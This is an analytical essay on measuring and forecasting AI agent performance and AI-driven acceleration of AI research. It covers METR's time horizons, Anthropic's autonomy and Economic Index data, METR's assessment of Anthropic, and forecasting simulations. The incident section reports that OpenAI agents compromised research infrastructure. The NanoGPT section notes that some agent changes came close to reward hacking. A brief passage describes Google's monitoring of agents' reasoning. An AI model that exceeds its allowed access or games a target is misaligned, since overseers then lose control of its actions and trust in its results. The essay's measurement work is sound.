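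The last figure matches Naam's, but this is partly luck, since it contains no adjustment for bad requests and lies far outside the two bands. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% length grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts, and the growth column shows the same for the rough calculation over a slightly longer period. But at 50%, the length doubled about every five months, which is within the range of METR's doubling times. Whether real-world progress appears to lag far behind the benchmarks or keep pace with them therefore depends on the threshold. Two points per month are too few to show which view is right, and changes in the mix of tasks could have affected either row.

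Naam is right that nobody should read a benchmark horizon as the length of research task an agent will reliably finish alone. His ratios of 33 and 41 are much less reliable than that claim, because they combine a projected horizon, a guess at human time, a strict definition of success and a threshold that is sensitive to all of these. They would therefore make a poor general correction for benchmark results.

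### How long users leave an agent alone

Anthropic's February 2026 study measures autonomy by how long Claude Code works before it stops or the user interrupts it, and doesn't try to compare agents with people. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, the median stretch of work was about 45 seconds and stayed fairly stable. The 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

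Run length rose steadily across several model releases. Anthropic argues that better models alone would have produced a jump at each release, so other factors must have contributed, such as growing trust or more ambitious tasks. Run length also depends on who uses the agent. The newsletter Latent Space points out that it dipped in early 2026, when the number of users suddenly doubled, and recovered with the release of Claude Opus 4.6. New users who start with small jobs would shorten the average run even if existing users didn't change how they worked.

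Users can approve each of the agent's actions or let it act without asking. Anthropic found that newer users approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share rose with experience. Users may have learned to trust the agent for good reason, or they may have tired of clicking. In the same study, data on Anthropic's own staff support the first explanation, at least within that company. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Less careful supervision could explain the drop in interventions, but not the higher success rate.

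Anthropic infers from these trends that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". It contrasts the trends with METR's time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. But METR measures that horizon by how long tasks take people, and an agent seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, close to the longest runs in the study. The median run of 45 seconds is better evidence of an overhang, although people may mostly ask for short tasks.

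Anthropic measured success more directly in its *Economic Index*, a series of reports on how people use Claude. For the January 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026), Claude answered questions about anonymised transcripts from November 2025, including how complex each task was and whether Claude had succeeded. The sample was a million conversations on Claude.ai, the chat service, and a million transcripts from the programming interface, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. Claude succeeded less often on more complex tasks, but the estimated speed-up rose more steeply with complexity than the success rate fell, so harder tasks could still bring larger gains.

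Anthropic also charts Claude's success against task length and presents the result as a complement to METR's time horizons. The two curves would probably differ even for the same model, because a user chatting with Claude can break a long task into pieces and correct each one before going on, help that an agent in a METR test can't rely on. Claude also judged its own success from the transcript alone, so a conversation would probably count as a success if the user was satisfied with a wrong answer.

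Users also don't bring a random sample of their work. If half of the four-hour tasks in a field suit Claude, and it completes 80% of those and 10% of the rest, a benchmark that sampled the field evenly would give a success rate of 45%. Users who have learned to bring suitable tasks nine times out of ten would see 73%. If users are better at avoiding unsuitable long tasks than unsuitable short ones, success will seem to fall more slowly with task length than it really does.

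Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) finds that more experienced users attempt higher-value tasks and are more likely to get a successful response. They may have become more skilled with practice, or people who got poor results may have given up before becoming experienced users. The OpenAI records are hard to interpret for a similar reason, since researchers who find agents useful run more of them. A new employee given an agent and assigned tasks might do worse than any of these records suggest.

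### Incidents without a total

Success rates describe ordinary use and provide little information about rare, serious failures, which are mostly documented in incident reports. OpenAI disclosed that in July 2026 it discovered agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July it temporarily shut down the service that runs the isolated environments used in training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

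A report like this can establish that a kind of failure is possible, which no number of uneventful sessions could rule out. It can also show which safeguards failed. It can't show how often such failures happen. The number of incidents that become public is

R = N × r × q

where N is the number of times people used agents, r the share of uses that caused an incident, and q the share of incidents that somebody noticed and reported. A rise in R could come from any of the three. OpenAI's researchers, for example, ran their agents for about 11 times as long per day in October as in May. If incidents had stayed equally common per hour of agent work, there would have been 11 times as many. If the count had merely tripled, agents would have become nearly four times safer per hour, while the headlines would have suggested the opposite.

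The reporting share q varies just as much. Google has built a monitoring platform that, according to Mowshowitz, checks agents' written reasoning and actions and alerts a dedicated response team. A company with such a system will find more incidents than one that waits for complaints, so it can appear more dangerous even though it is more careful. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database depend largely on press coverage, which favours dramatic cases, so they rarely include less visible errors such as an agent changing the wrong customer record.

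To calculate an incident rate, an outsider would need the number of sessions or hours of agent work for each kind of task, a fixed definition of an incident, and some idea of how thoroughly the developer looked for incidents. OpenAI's September post gives medians, percentiles and ratios of agent time to human time, which are useful for following trends but can't be used as the denominator of an incident rate.

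The AI Agent Index, a public database that academic researchers started in 2025, records what developers disclose about deployed agents. It lists each agent's components, intended uses and risk management measures, based on public documents and correspondence with the developer. The first edition contained plenty of information about what the agents could do but little about safety testing and risk management. Because the index measures disclosure, a blank entry could mean either that the developer ran no tests or that it didn't publish the results.

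The largest developers have since published much more, but unevenly. Naam criticises Anthropic for not releasing success data as detailed as OpenAI's, although METR has examined some of Anthropic's internal records. Mowshowitz found that Google's 217-page safety report often gave scores without enough context to interpret them, and that it sometimes changed which older model it compared the new one with, so that the new one always came out ahead. OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to track and publish indicators of how far AI is speeding up its own development, but a rule limited to those indicators would not require companies to publish the totals needed to calculate an incident rate.

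## Whether agents are speeding up AI research

How much AI is speeding up its own development matters to forecasters because, if agents help researchers build better agents faster, forecasts based on past trends will underestimate later progress. On METR's tasks, the time horizon of models released since 2023 has doubled about every 131 days. It would grow nearly 50-fold in two years at that pace, and more than 2,000-fold if the pace doubled.

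METR (2026) says it studies recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, because it needs to forecast capabilities. Experts in METR's pilot survey, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), thought a large effect was possible but unlikely this decade. They gave a median chance of 20% that the growth rate of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 8%.

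### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from a single company, Anthropic, which invited METR to examine its internal data. METR did so from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

According to METR's summary, quoted by Mowshowitz, the information it saw included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, counts of code changes, spending on agents, and surveys in which staff estimated how much AI helped them. METR also held about 15 interviews and met often with two of Anthropic's specialists in measuring acceleration. Anthropic held back a small amount of information it considered too sensitive. METR takes no payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development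 amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies give it access to their models.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's capability index, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast it rose before and after October 2025:

A = (index points per year since October 2025) / (index points per year before)

The estimate of A is 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so Anthropic gained about as much in the past year as in the two years before. METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with different benchmarks and without certain models. Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours reports in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* that almost every version gave an estimate near two.

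Overall, METR thinks Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This wider range is an opinion based on much more than the index, and METR's team didn't fully agree on it.

The result depends partly on models the public has never used. Three of them finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's document on its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Mowshowitz grants that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no change of pace otherwise.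 Forecasters who fit trends to released models may therefore notice an acceleration months late.

METR lists reasons the figure could be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and messier work may not have sped up as much. Anthropic's early progress may also have been unusually slow, which would inflate any comparison with it. If the company's normal pace was a quarter higher than its measured pace before October 2025, A falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. The speed-up looks smaller when METR compares Anthropic with other companies instead of with its own past. Anthropic may have been catching up, or its models may have been less tuned to the benchmarks than its rivals' models.

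The estimate could also be too low. According to METR, some growth rates seem to have risen further recently, and the index has sometimes understated changes in real-world impact. In mathematics, for example, AI's benchmark scores haven't started rising much faster, even though AI has started solving famous open problems.

### One jump or a faster pace?

The philosopher Toby Ord, who earlier proposed that agents fail at a constant rate, accepts the scores but thinks they partly reflect a one-off jump in ability. Such a jump usually comes with a much larger training run, like the one that produced Claude Mythos Preview. After allowing for it, he finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

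In round numbers, suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and rose by 19 in the past year. Ord treats about 5 of those points as a jump that won't recur every year, leaving 14. But if the earlier period also contained large training runs, the old pace of 10 already includes some jumps, and removing only the latest one understates the acceleration.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the benchmark scores are the main evidence Anthropic allowed METR to publish, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR says the unpublished evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, but outsiders can't check that evidence. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result, but was convinced after testing it as far as public data allow.

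### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A faster pace could have causes other than AI. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano argue that rising spending and other inputs explain much of the change. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

METR is confident that training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Anthropic uses far more compute than it used to, but the amount was already growing before October 2025, and only faster growth could raise the pace. Suppose growing compute supplied 5 of the old 10 points a year. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, it still supplies 5 of the new 19, so everything else must have gone from 5 points to 14. In this simple model, steady growth in compute means that the rest of the research sped up more (2.8 times) than the overall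 pace did (1.9 times).

The argument covers only training compute, but a company can also spend more on staff, data and compute for experiments. Rodriguez reports that a hiring spree, a large amount of new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. This is fairly convincing for a single breakthrough but less so for hiring, because a company can keep hiring faster every quarter. METR saw headcount and could allow for it, but the public can't tell how much difference it made.

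Research advances can also speed up AI progress even if AI did none of the research. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and linked it to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These models first appeared in 2024, so they can't easily explain a change of pace that began in October 2025, but a later, similar advance could.

The 80% refers to the increase in pace, so it doesn't mean that AI does 80% of the research. If f is AI's share of the increase, the research now goes faster than it would without that contribution by a factor of

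A / [1 + (1 − f) × (A − 1)]

The denominator is the pace Anthropic would have reached from the other causes alone.

| Pace compared with before (A) | AI's share of the increase (f) | Pace from other causes alone | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 80% | 1.40 | 2.1 times |
| 1.9 | 80% | 1.18 | 1.6 times |
| 1.9 | 50% | 1.45 | 1.3 times |
| 1.4 | 80% | 1.08 | 1.3 times |
| 1.4 | 50% | 1.20 | 1.2 times |

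If Ord's figure is right and AI deserves only half the credit, AI has still made Anthropic's research nearly a fifth faster. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the speed-up factor is closer to 1.2 or 1.6. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, who studies risks from AI, had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. After reading the report, Greenblatt said he had been seriously wrong.

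The published evidence for AI's role is mostly indirect. The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. By Anthropic's own count, the share of the company's research work that Claude did from start to finish, under human supervision, rose from almost none in early 2026 to about a quarter by August.

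Informal polls on the company's Slack gave a much higher figure. Staff who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. Its trial with open-source programmers had shown how badly people can misjudge their own speed, and METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

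Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, the effect on the company could be modest. If AI makes people 12 times as fast at half of the work in research, and the other half takes as long as before, research as a whole goes 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) = 1.85 times as fast. Speeding up the first half further could never make the whole more than twice as fast. METR found no evidence of a significant bottleneck of this sort in the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, data or computing power. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

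Counts of code have the same problem. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that if the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions or his conclusion. His assumption about wordiness is doubtful because AI-written code tends to be longer.

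METR's full report ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA*, the removed material included estimates of acceleration in training, how much progress came from compute, data and algorithms, forecasts for future models, and the analysis of several bottlenecks. Outsiders would need this evidence to test the argument about inputs. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

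METR was free to publish its conclusions, and acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgment more than they should. It also says that much of the unpublished evidence has several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the question. Outsiders can partly check the measurement of 1.9, but the 80% figure is a well-informed team's opinion.

### Anthropic's own threshold

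Anthropic's threshold for acceleration is the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez reports that the company planned to have made its models much harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development, by the time it reached that threshold.

In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. In a separate review, METR wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". After the investigation, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market launch that it had crossed the threshold, citing the current pace and what it expected from its next models. The company was still evaluating what this implied.

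The index can't show when the crossing happened, because the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 extends well below and above 2. If Anthropic had waited until the whole interval was above 2, it might have acted many months late. The threshold's wording also matters. With METR's central figures, the company's total pace has roughly doubled, but AI alone makes research only 1.6 times as fast, so the company would be further from a threshold that counted only AI's contribution.

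### What an agent achieves on a budget

METR has also tested agents on AI research without human help. In a July note, METR (2026) proposes the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and people achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to do better than people on small budgets, because they find the easy improvements quickly, but worse on large budgets.

METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Some of the techniques have proved useful elsewhere. Muon, a training method invented for the contest, is now widely used.

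To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. The two had spent about 142 hours on improvements totalling 9.8%, or 14 to 15 hours for each 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind all the records, and raised the model's estimates by 58% because they were too low for the six records with known times. This gave about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 for each 1%, which METR rounds to $2,500.

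The true price could be much higher, because the estimate leaves out around 500 hours that one of the two contributors spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. That is about 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the 24 hours that the two contributors reported for an average record.

More surprisingly, the cost of a 1% improvement hardly changed as training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half, although the easy ideas should have been running out. A standard economic model of research describes this with

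growth rate of efficiency = R × E^(−β)

where R is research effort, E is the efficiency already achieved and β measures how quickly further progress gets harder. Each doubling of E multiplies the effort needed for another 1% by 2^β. Since the effort stayed about the same over one doubling, β was close to zero. If that were true of AI research in general, doubling the effort would double the pace permanently, while with a larger β the gain would fade. METR doubts that the result would hold over a wider range.

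For the agents' side of the comparison, METR ran six models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each started from record 78, set in March 2026, and could spend up to $10,000 over five days on its own tokens and computing power for experiments. METR then retested the results, because training times vary from run to run and an agent that tries hundreds of variants will find some that look faster by luck.

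All the apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 was luck of this kind, so their expenditure horizon was $0. The other four had horizons from $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest, meaning that with $3,300 it achieved a speed-up of about 1.3%, as much as the same money would buy in human work. By the end of its run, its speed-up had reached only about 1.5%.

These horizons depend heavily on the assumed price of human work.

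| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Even the order of the two models reverses in the top row. The $14,400 is also more than METR spent on any run, so using it means extrapolating the agent's curve beyond the data. The size of the speed-up is more reliable than the horizon because it doesn't depend on the assumed cost of an hour of human work.

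The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes and would have accepted about 70% of the ideas, but those ideas account for only about 60% of Claude Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He particularly liked GPT-5.5's faster data loading. He described most of the rest as "mostly fiddling with knobs", which is unlikely to help with other models. Some changes came close to reward hacking, such as stopping training the first time the model happened to reach the target.

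METR's setup probably made the agents look expensive. The agents had constant access to 32 processors, and experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, while the human price includes no computing costs. The two contributors spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on computing power for all their records. But the agents' progress levelled off so early that cheaper experiments would not change the horizons much. Record 78 already contained some improvements made by AI, which left fewer easy ones to find.

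METR concludes that agents working alone have had little effect on the contest, in which people have invested an estimated $250,000 of work. AI could still be greatly speeding up research at Anthropic, where it mostly assists researchers. To measure that kind of help in the contest, METR would need another experiment that compares the same people working with and without AI.

The tested models are also weaker than those Anthropic was using by October. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the test didn't include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says that Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends and needs 26% fewer steps on average for similar performance. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, Opus 5 scored 30.2%, compared with 1.5% for Opus 4.8. The improvement on unfamiliar games could matter more for the expenditure horizon,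 because finding new kinds of ideas would raise the level at which an agent's progress stops, while saving steps only reduces the cost of reaching that level. If an agent's progress no longer levelled off sooner than people's, the two curves might never cross and the agent would have no expenditure horizon. METR would then describe the agent as it describes people, by the cost of another 1% improvement.

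## Forecasting future agent performance

The simplest way to forecast agents' performance is to extend a past trend without explaining it. Forecasters also combine many tests into one index, predict results on tests that are hard to run from results on easier ones, or simulate the research that produces better agents. Each of these methods can add information, but it also adds assumptions that forecasters can't fully test against past data.

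### Extending a trend

To extend the time-horizon trend, a forecaster needs the present horizon h and the doubling time D. The time until agents reach a longer horizon H is

T = D × log₂(H / h)

A popular target for forecasts of AI agents' time horizons is 167 hours, a working month. Benjamin Todd projected that the best models of late 2026 would have a horizon of 30 to 40 hours. Going from 40 to 167 hours takes 2.06 doublings, or about 7 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which was METR's original figure for models released since 2024. At the older rate of one doubling every 7 months, it would take about 14 months.

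| Present horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 11 months | 21 months |
| 40 hours | 7 months | 14 months |
| 80 hours | 4 months | 7 months |

If the starting estimate is wrong by a factor of two, the date moves by a full doubling time. Errors of that size are quite possible, because Todd's figure isn't a direct measurement and even direct measurements are imprecise. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The two ends are 3.6 doublings apart, which is a difference of 13 months at the faster rate and 25 at the slower one.

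The doubling time matters more for distant targets. A working year of 2,000 hours is 5.6 doublings from 40 hours, so it is 20 months away at the faster rate and 40 months away at the slower one. Errors in the starting point and the doubling time can also compound. If METR overestimates the newest model's time horizon, the starting point is too high and the fitted trend is too steep, and both errors make the target look closer.

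The formula also assumes that growth stays exponential. METR compared an exponential curve with a straight line and with a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, and the exponential fit the data for models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better. METR didn't fit an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, because it saw no sign of a slowdown. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data would have produced very different ceilings. The good exponential fit is therefore little evidence about when growth might slow.

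Ajeya Cotra, writing on Planned Obsolescence, gives a reason why horizons might instead grow faster than exponentially. Teams routinely split a month-long project among several people, which nobody can usefully do with an hour of debugging. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks and divide larger projects into pieces of that size, they might make steady progress on projects of any length. Their horizon, measured by how long one person would need, would then rise sharply without a matching jump in ability. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. One of her colleagues proposes measuring long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need, so a year of work that a team can finish in a week would count as a week.

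### One index from many tests

A time horizon requires tasks with known human times, which are scarce. The Epoch Capabilities Index requires only benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues set out the method in December 2025 in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, explains and criticises it. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

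where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is a slope that reflects how sharply the benchmark separates models. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. With a slope of 1, a model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty, 88% when it is two units above, and 27% when it is one unit below.

Two models that never took the same test can be compared through a third model that took both of their tests. Suppose an old model scores 27% on an old test and a middle one scores 88%, which puts them three units apart. On a harder test, the middle model scores 27% and a new model scores 50%, a gap of one unit. The new model is then four units above the old one. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from about 200 models and 50 benchmarks. Most of the models were tested on fewer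 than half of the benchmarks, so comparisons between distant generations can depend on few scores.

The slopes matter too, because the same two scores would be half a unit apart instead of one if the harder test had a slope of 2. The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary. GPT-5's index value went from 2.7 to 150 when Epoch AI changed the scale, so it makes no sense to call one model 10% more capable than another on this index. Temperatures in Celsius have the same limitation, but a rise of ten degrees is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale.

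Lewis objects that the index doesn't have even this property. The size of a gap between two models depends on the choice of σ, and different choices fit the data almost equally well. When Ho and colleagues replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, it explained almost the same share of the variation in scores (87% instead of 86%). Going from 88% to 98% on a test is nearly twice as large an improvement as going from 27% to 50% with the S-curve, but less than half as large with the straight line. A trend that is straight on one version of the index would therefore be curved on the other.

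A further complication is that developers design benchmarks to separate the models of their time. The index rose faster from 2024, around when reasoning models and many new benchmarks of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared. Lewis finds that benchmarks released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. If the new tests shifted the index towards skills at which the new models were unusually strong, part of the acceleration could be an artefact. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallower slope, showed no acceleration. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since the newer tests may separate models better, in which case the index handles them correctly.

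Equal increases in time horizon needn't be equal increases in ability, even though an hour is a real unit. METR's estimate rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. If every extra minute meant the same gain in ability, that one upgrade would have been a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. Lewis suggests that the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, so steady progress by agents would make their horizons grow exponentially. On METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 percentage points more tasks solved.

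He also finds that METR's trend steepens at about the point where agents have solved the shortest quarter of the tasks and their progress begins to depend on longer ones. Small differences in reliability matter more on long tasks, because every step has to succeed. An agent that succeeds on 99% of steps completes 82% of 20-step tasks, while one that succeeds on 97% completes only 54%. The shift to longer tasks could therefore make steady progress look faster. If so, the index and the time horizon may have accelerated in 2024 partly for the same reason, and their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

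The ordering of models largely holds despite the objection. Lewis finds a correlation of about 0.97 between the index and a plain ranking of the models, and large gaps stay large under any reasonable curve. Forecasts of something observable, such as the share of a particular set of tasks that agents will solve next December, are also meaningful. The objection applies most to claims about how much faster progress has become, such as METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace rose 1.9 times. METR's checks with other methods and benchmarks wouldn't detect a bias shared by most recent benchmarks.

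### Forecasting an expensive result from a cheap one

*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) predicts a model's score on an agent benchmark from its answers to ordinary test questions, which need no scaffold or simulated environment. The study used 14 models, 19 question-answering benchmarks and four agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and GAIA, a test of general assistants.

The method selects questions in two ways. The first picks questions that rank models in nearly the same order as the agent benchmark does. The second also favours questions that capture the main differences between models across the whole pool. A linear regression then predicts a model's agent score from its answers. Song and colleagues tested the predictions by leaving out one model at a time, fitting the regression to the others and predicting the missing score.

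The average error was under 4 percentage points, and the method put about 85% of pairs of models in the right order. A hundred questions cost about a dollar with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with roughly $600 for one full run of SWE-bench Verified. A developer could afford to run such a test every day during training. But an error of 4 points is larger than many gaps between leading models, so the method can't replace the full benchmark for comparing models with similar scores.

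The small number of models is a bigger concern. The 19 benchmarks contain almost 60,000 questions, so some will match the ranking of 14 models by chance. Song and colleagues found that standard regressions on the whole pool overfitted, so they select questions separately. Testing on omitted models is a reasonable safeguard, but those models came from the same period as the others. A new training method could improve an agent's persistence over hundreds of steps without changing its answers to short questions. A better scaffold would also raise the agent score but leave the prediction unchanged.

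*EdgeBench* (2026), from the ByteDance research group Seed, tests whether an agent's early progress on a long job predicts its later progress. The 134 tasks include scientific problems, large software projects and formal mathematics, and took experts an estimated 57 hours on average. Agents work for at least 12 hours and can submit their work repeatedly for feedback. Seed ran five models three times on each task and fitted their average best score so far with

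S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

where t is the time worked, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time at which the agent reaches half the ceiling, and β determines how steep the curve is. Suppose S_max is 60 points, t_mid is 2 hours and β is 0.8. The agent then has 43 points after 6.5 hours and 48 after 12.

Seed fitted the curve to only the first 6.5 hours and predicted the rest. For all five models, the typical error up to 12 hours was less than one point, which is accurate enough to decide whether to pay for another five hours, at least across a large set of tasks. Progress on individual tasks was much less regular, with long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs, so the forecast is a poor guide to whether a particular project is about to succeed.

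The accuracy is less surprising given that the forecast covers less than one doubling of working time, the curve averages 134 tasks, and a best score so far can never fall. Three other S-curves fitted almost as well, with errors of about 0.40 points compared with 0.39. The curves are hard to tell apart in the data but can imply different ceilings. Seed found that the same kind of curve fitted runs of up to 72 hours on 18 tasks, but this was a fit to completed runs, not a forecast.

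Both methods predict results for existing models, so forecasting the performance of next year's agents still requires extending a trend across model generations. Seed found that the speed at which leading agents learn from their environment has doubled about every three months since September 2025, but this trend is based on less than a year of data.

### Simulating AI research

None of these methods accounts for the possibility that better agents will speed up the development of their successors. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, builds that feedback into a simulation. In the simulation, as effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grows, AI takes over more coding and gets better at choosing which experiments to run. Algorithms then improve faster, which raises effective compute further.

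The simulation needs an estimate of how much effective compute is enough for an "automated coder". The group defines this as AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The first version relied on time horizons, but nobody knows which horizon corresponds to this milestone, or whether any does. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two alternatives, the leading AI company's revenue and coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes the company's programmers.

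They prefer uplift, and give a simple version that doesn't need the simulation. If U is the present uplift and U − 1 doubles every D months, the time until uplift reaches a level V is

T = D × log₂((V − 1) / (U − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of 5 months for the part of the uplift above 1, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Reaching 20 would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. However, estimates of present uplift ranged from 1.04, based on METR's second experiment with programmers, to 4, in a survey of Anthropic's staff. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to May 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to September 2027. An error in the estimate of present uplift can therefore shift the forecast by a year or so, even if everything else is right.

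In the full simulation, Kokotajlo found that horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates, and took this as a reason for more confidence. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Their overall median dates for an automated coder still differed by more than two years: November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland, whose 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

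METR's investigation at Anthropic changed these forecasts within three months. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) started from METR's findings that the pace of progress had doubled and that AI accounted for 80% of the speed-up, which together imply that AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the simulation, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

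All of the update's contributors now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This milestone is more demanding than an automated coder and requires AI that a company would prefer, on its own, to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The contributors also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

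The updated simulation included only runs in which AI made progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026, and the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 moved the dates later. Going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is already rapid, since the part above 1 doubles every 3.3 months, but the runs behind the February date typically accelerated even faster.

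This filtering has another weakness. The simulation had treated the observed speed-up as very unlikely, so the remaining runs are extreme cases. If the speed-up was surprising because the simulation left something out, those runs match it for the wrong reason, and their later predictions may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for what they had missed but reached no strong conclusions.

They also tried simpler extrapolations that leave out further feedback. Most gave dates between July and December 2027, but extrapolating the uplift reported by staff gave mid-2028. Several of these estimates depend on the same data from Anthropic, so they agree more closely than independent estimates would.

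The forecast date of a milestone depends on the assumed speed-up. Suppose the milestone requires 24 months of progress at the old pace. In the last column, the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months.

| Speed-up from AI today | Time needed if it stays constant | Time needed if it keeps growing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 20 months | 15 months |
| 1.3 | 18 months | 13 months |
| 1.7 | 14 months | 10 months |

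Most of the dispute about METR's findings is over speed-ups between 1.2 and 1.7, a difference that moves the date by five or six months. Whether the speed-up keeps growing matters about as much, and more if the milestone is further away than forecasters think. With 48 months of progress left and a speed-up of 1.7 today, reaching the milestone takes 28 months if the speed-up stays constant but only 15 if it keeps growing. A simulation with strong feedback can therefore give an early date even when the distance is badly underestimated, so the continued growth of the speed-up is the assumption most worth challenging.

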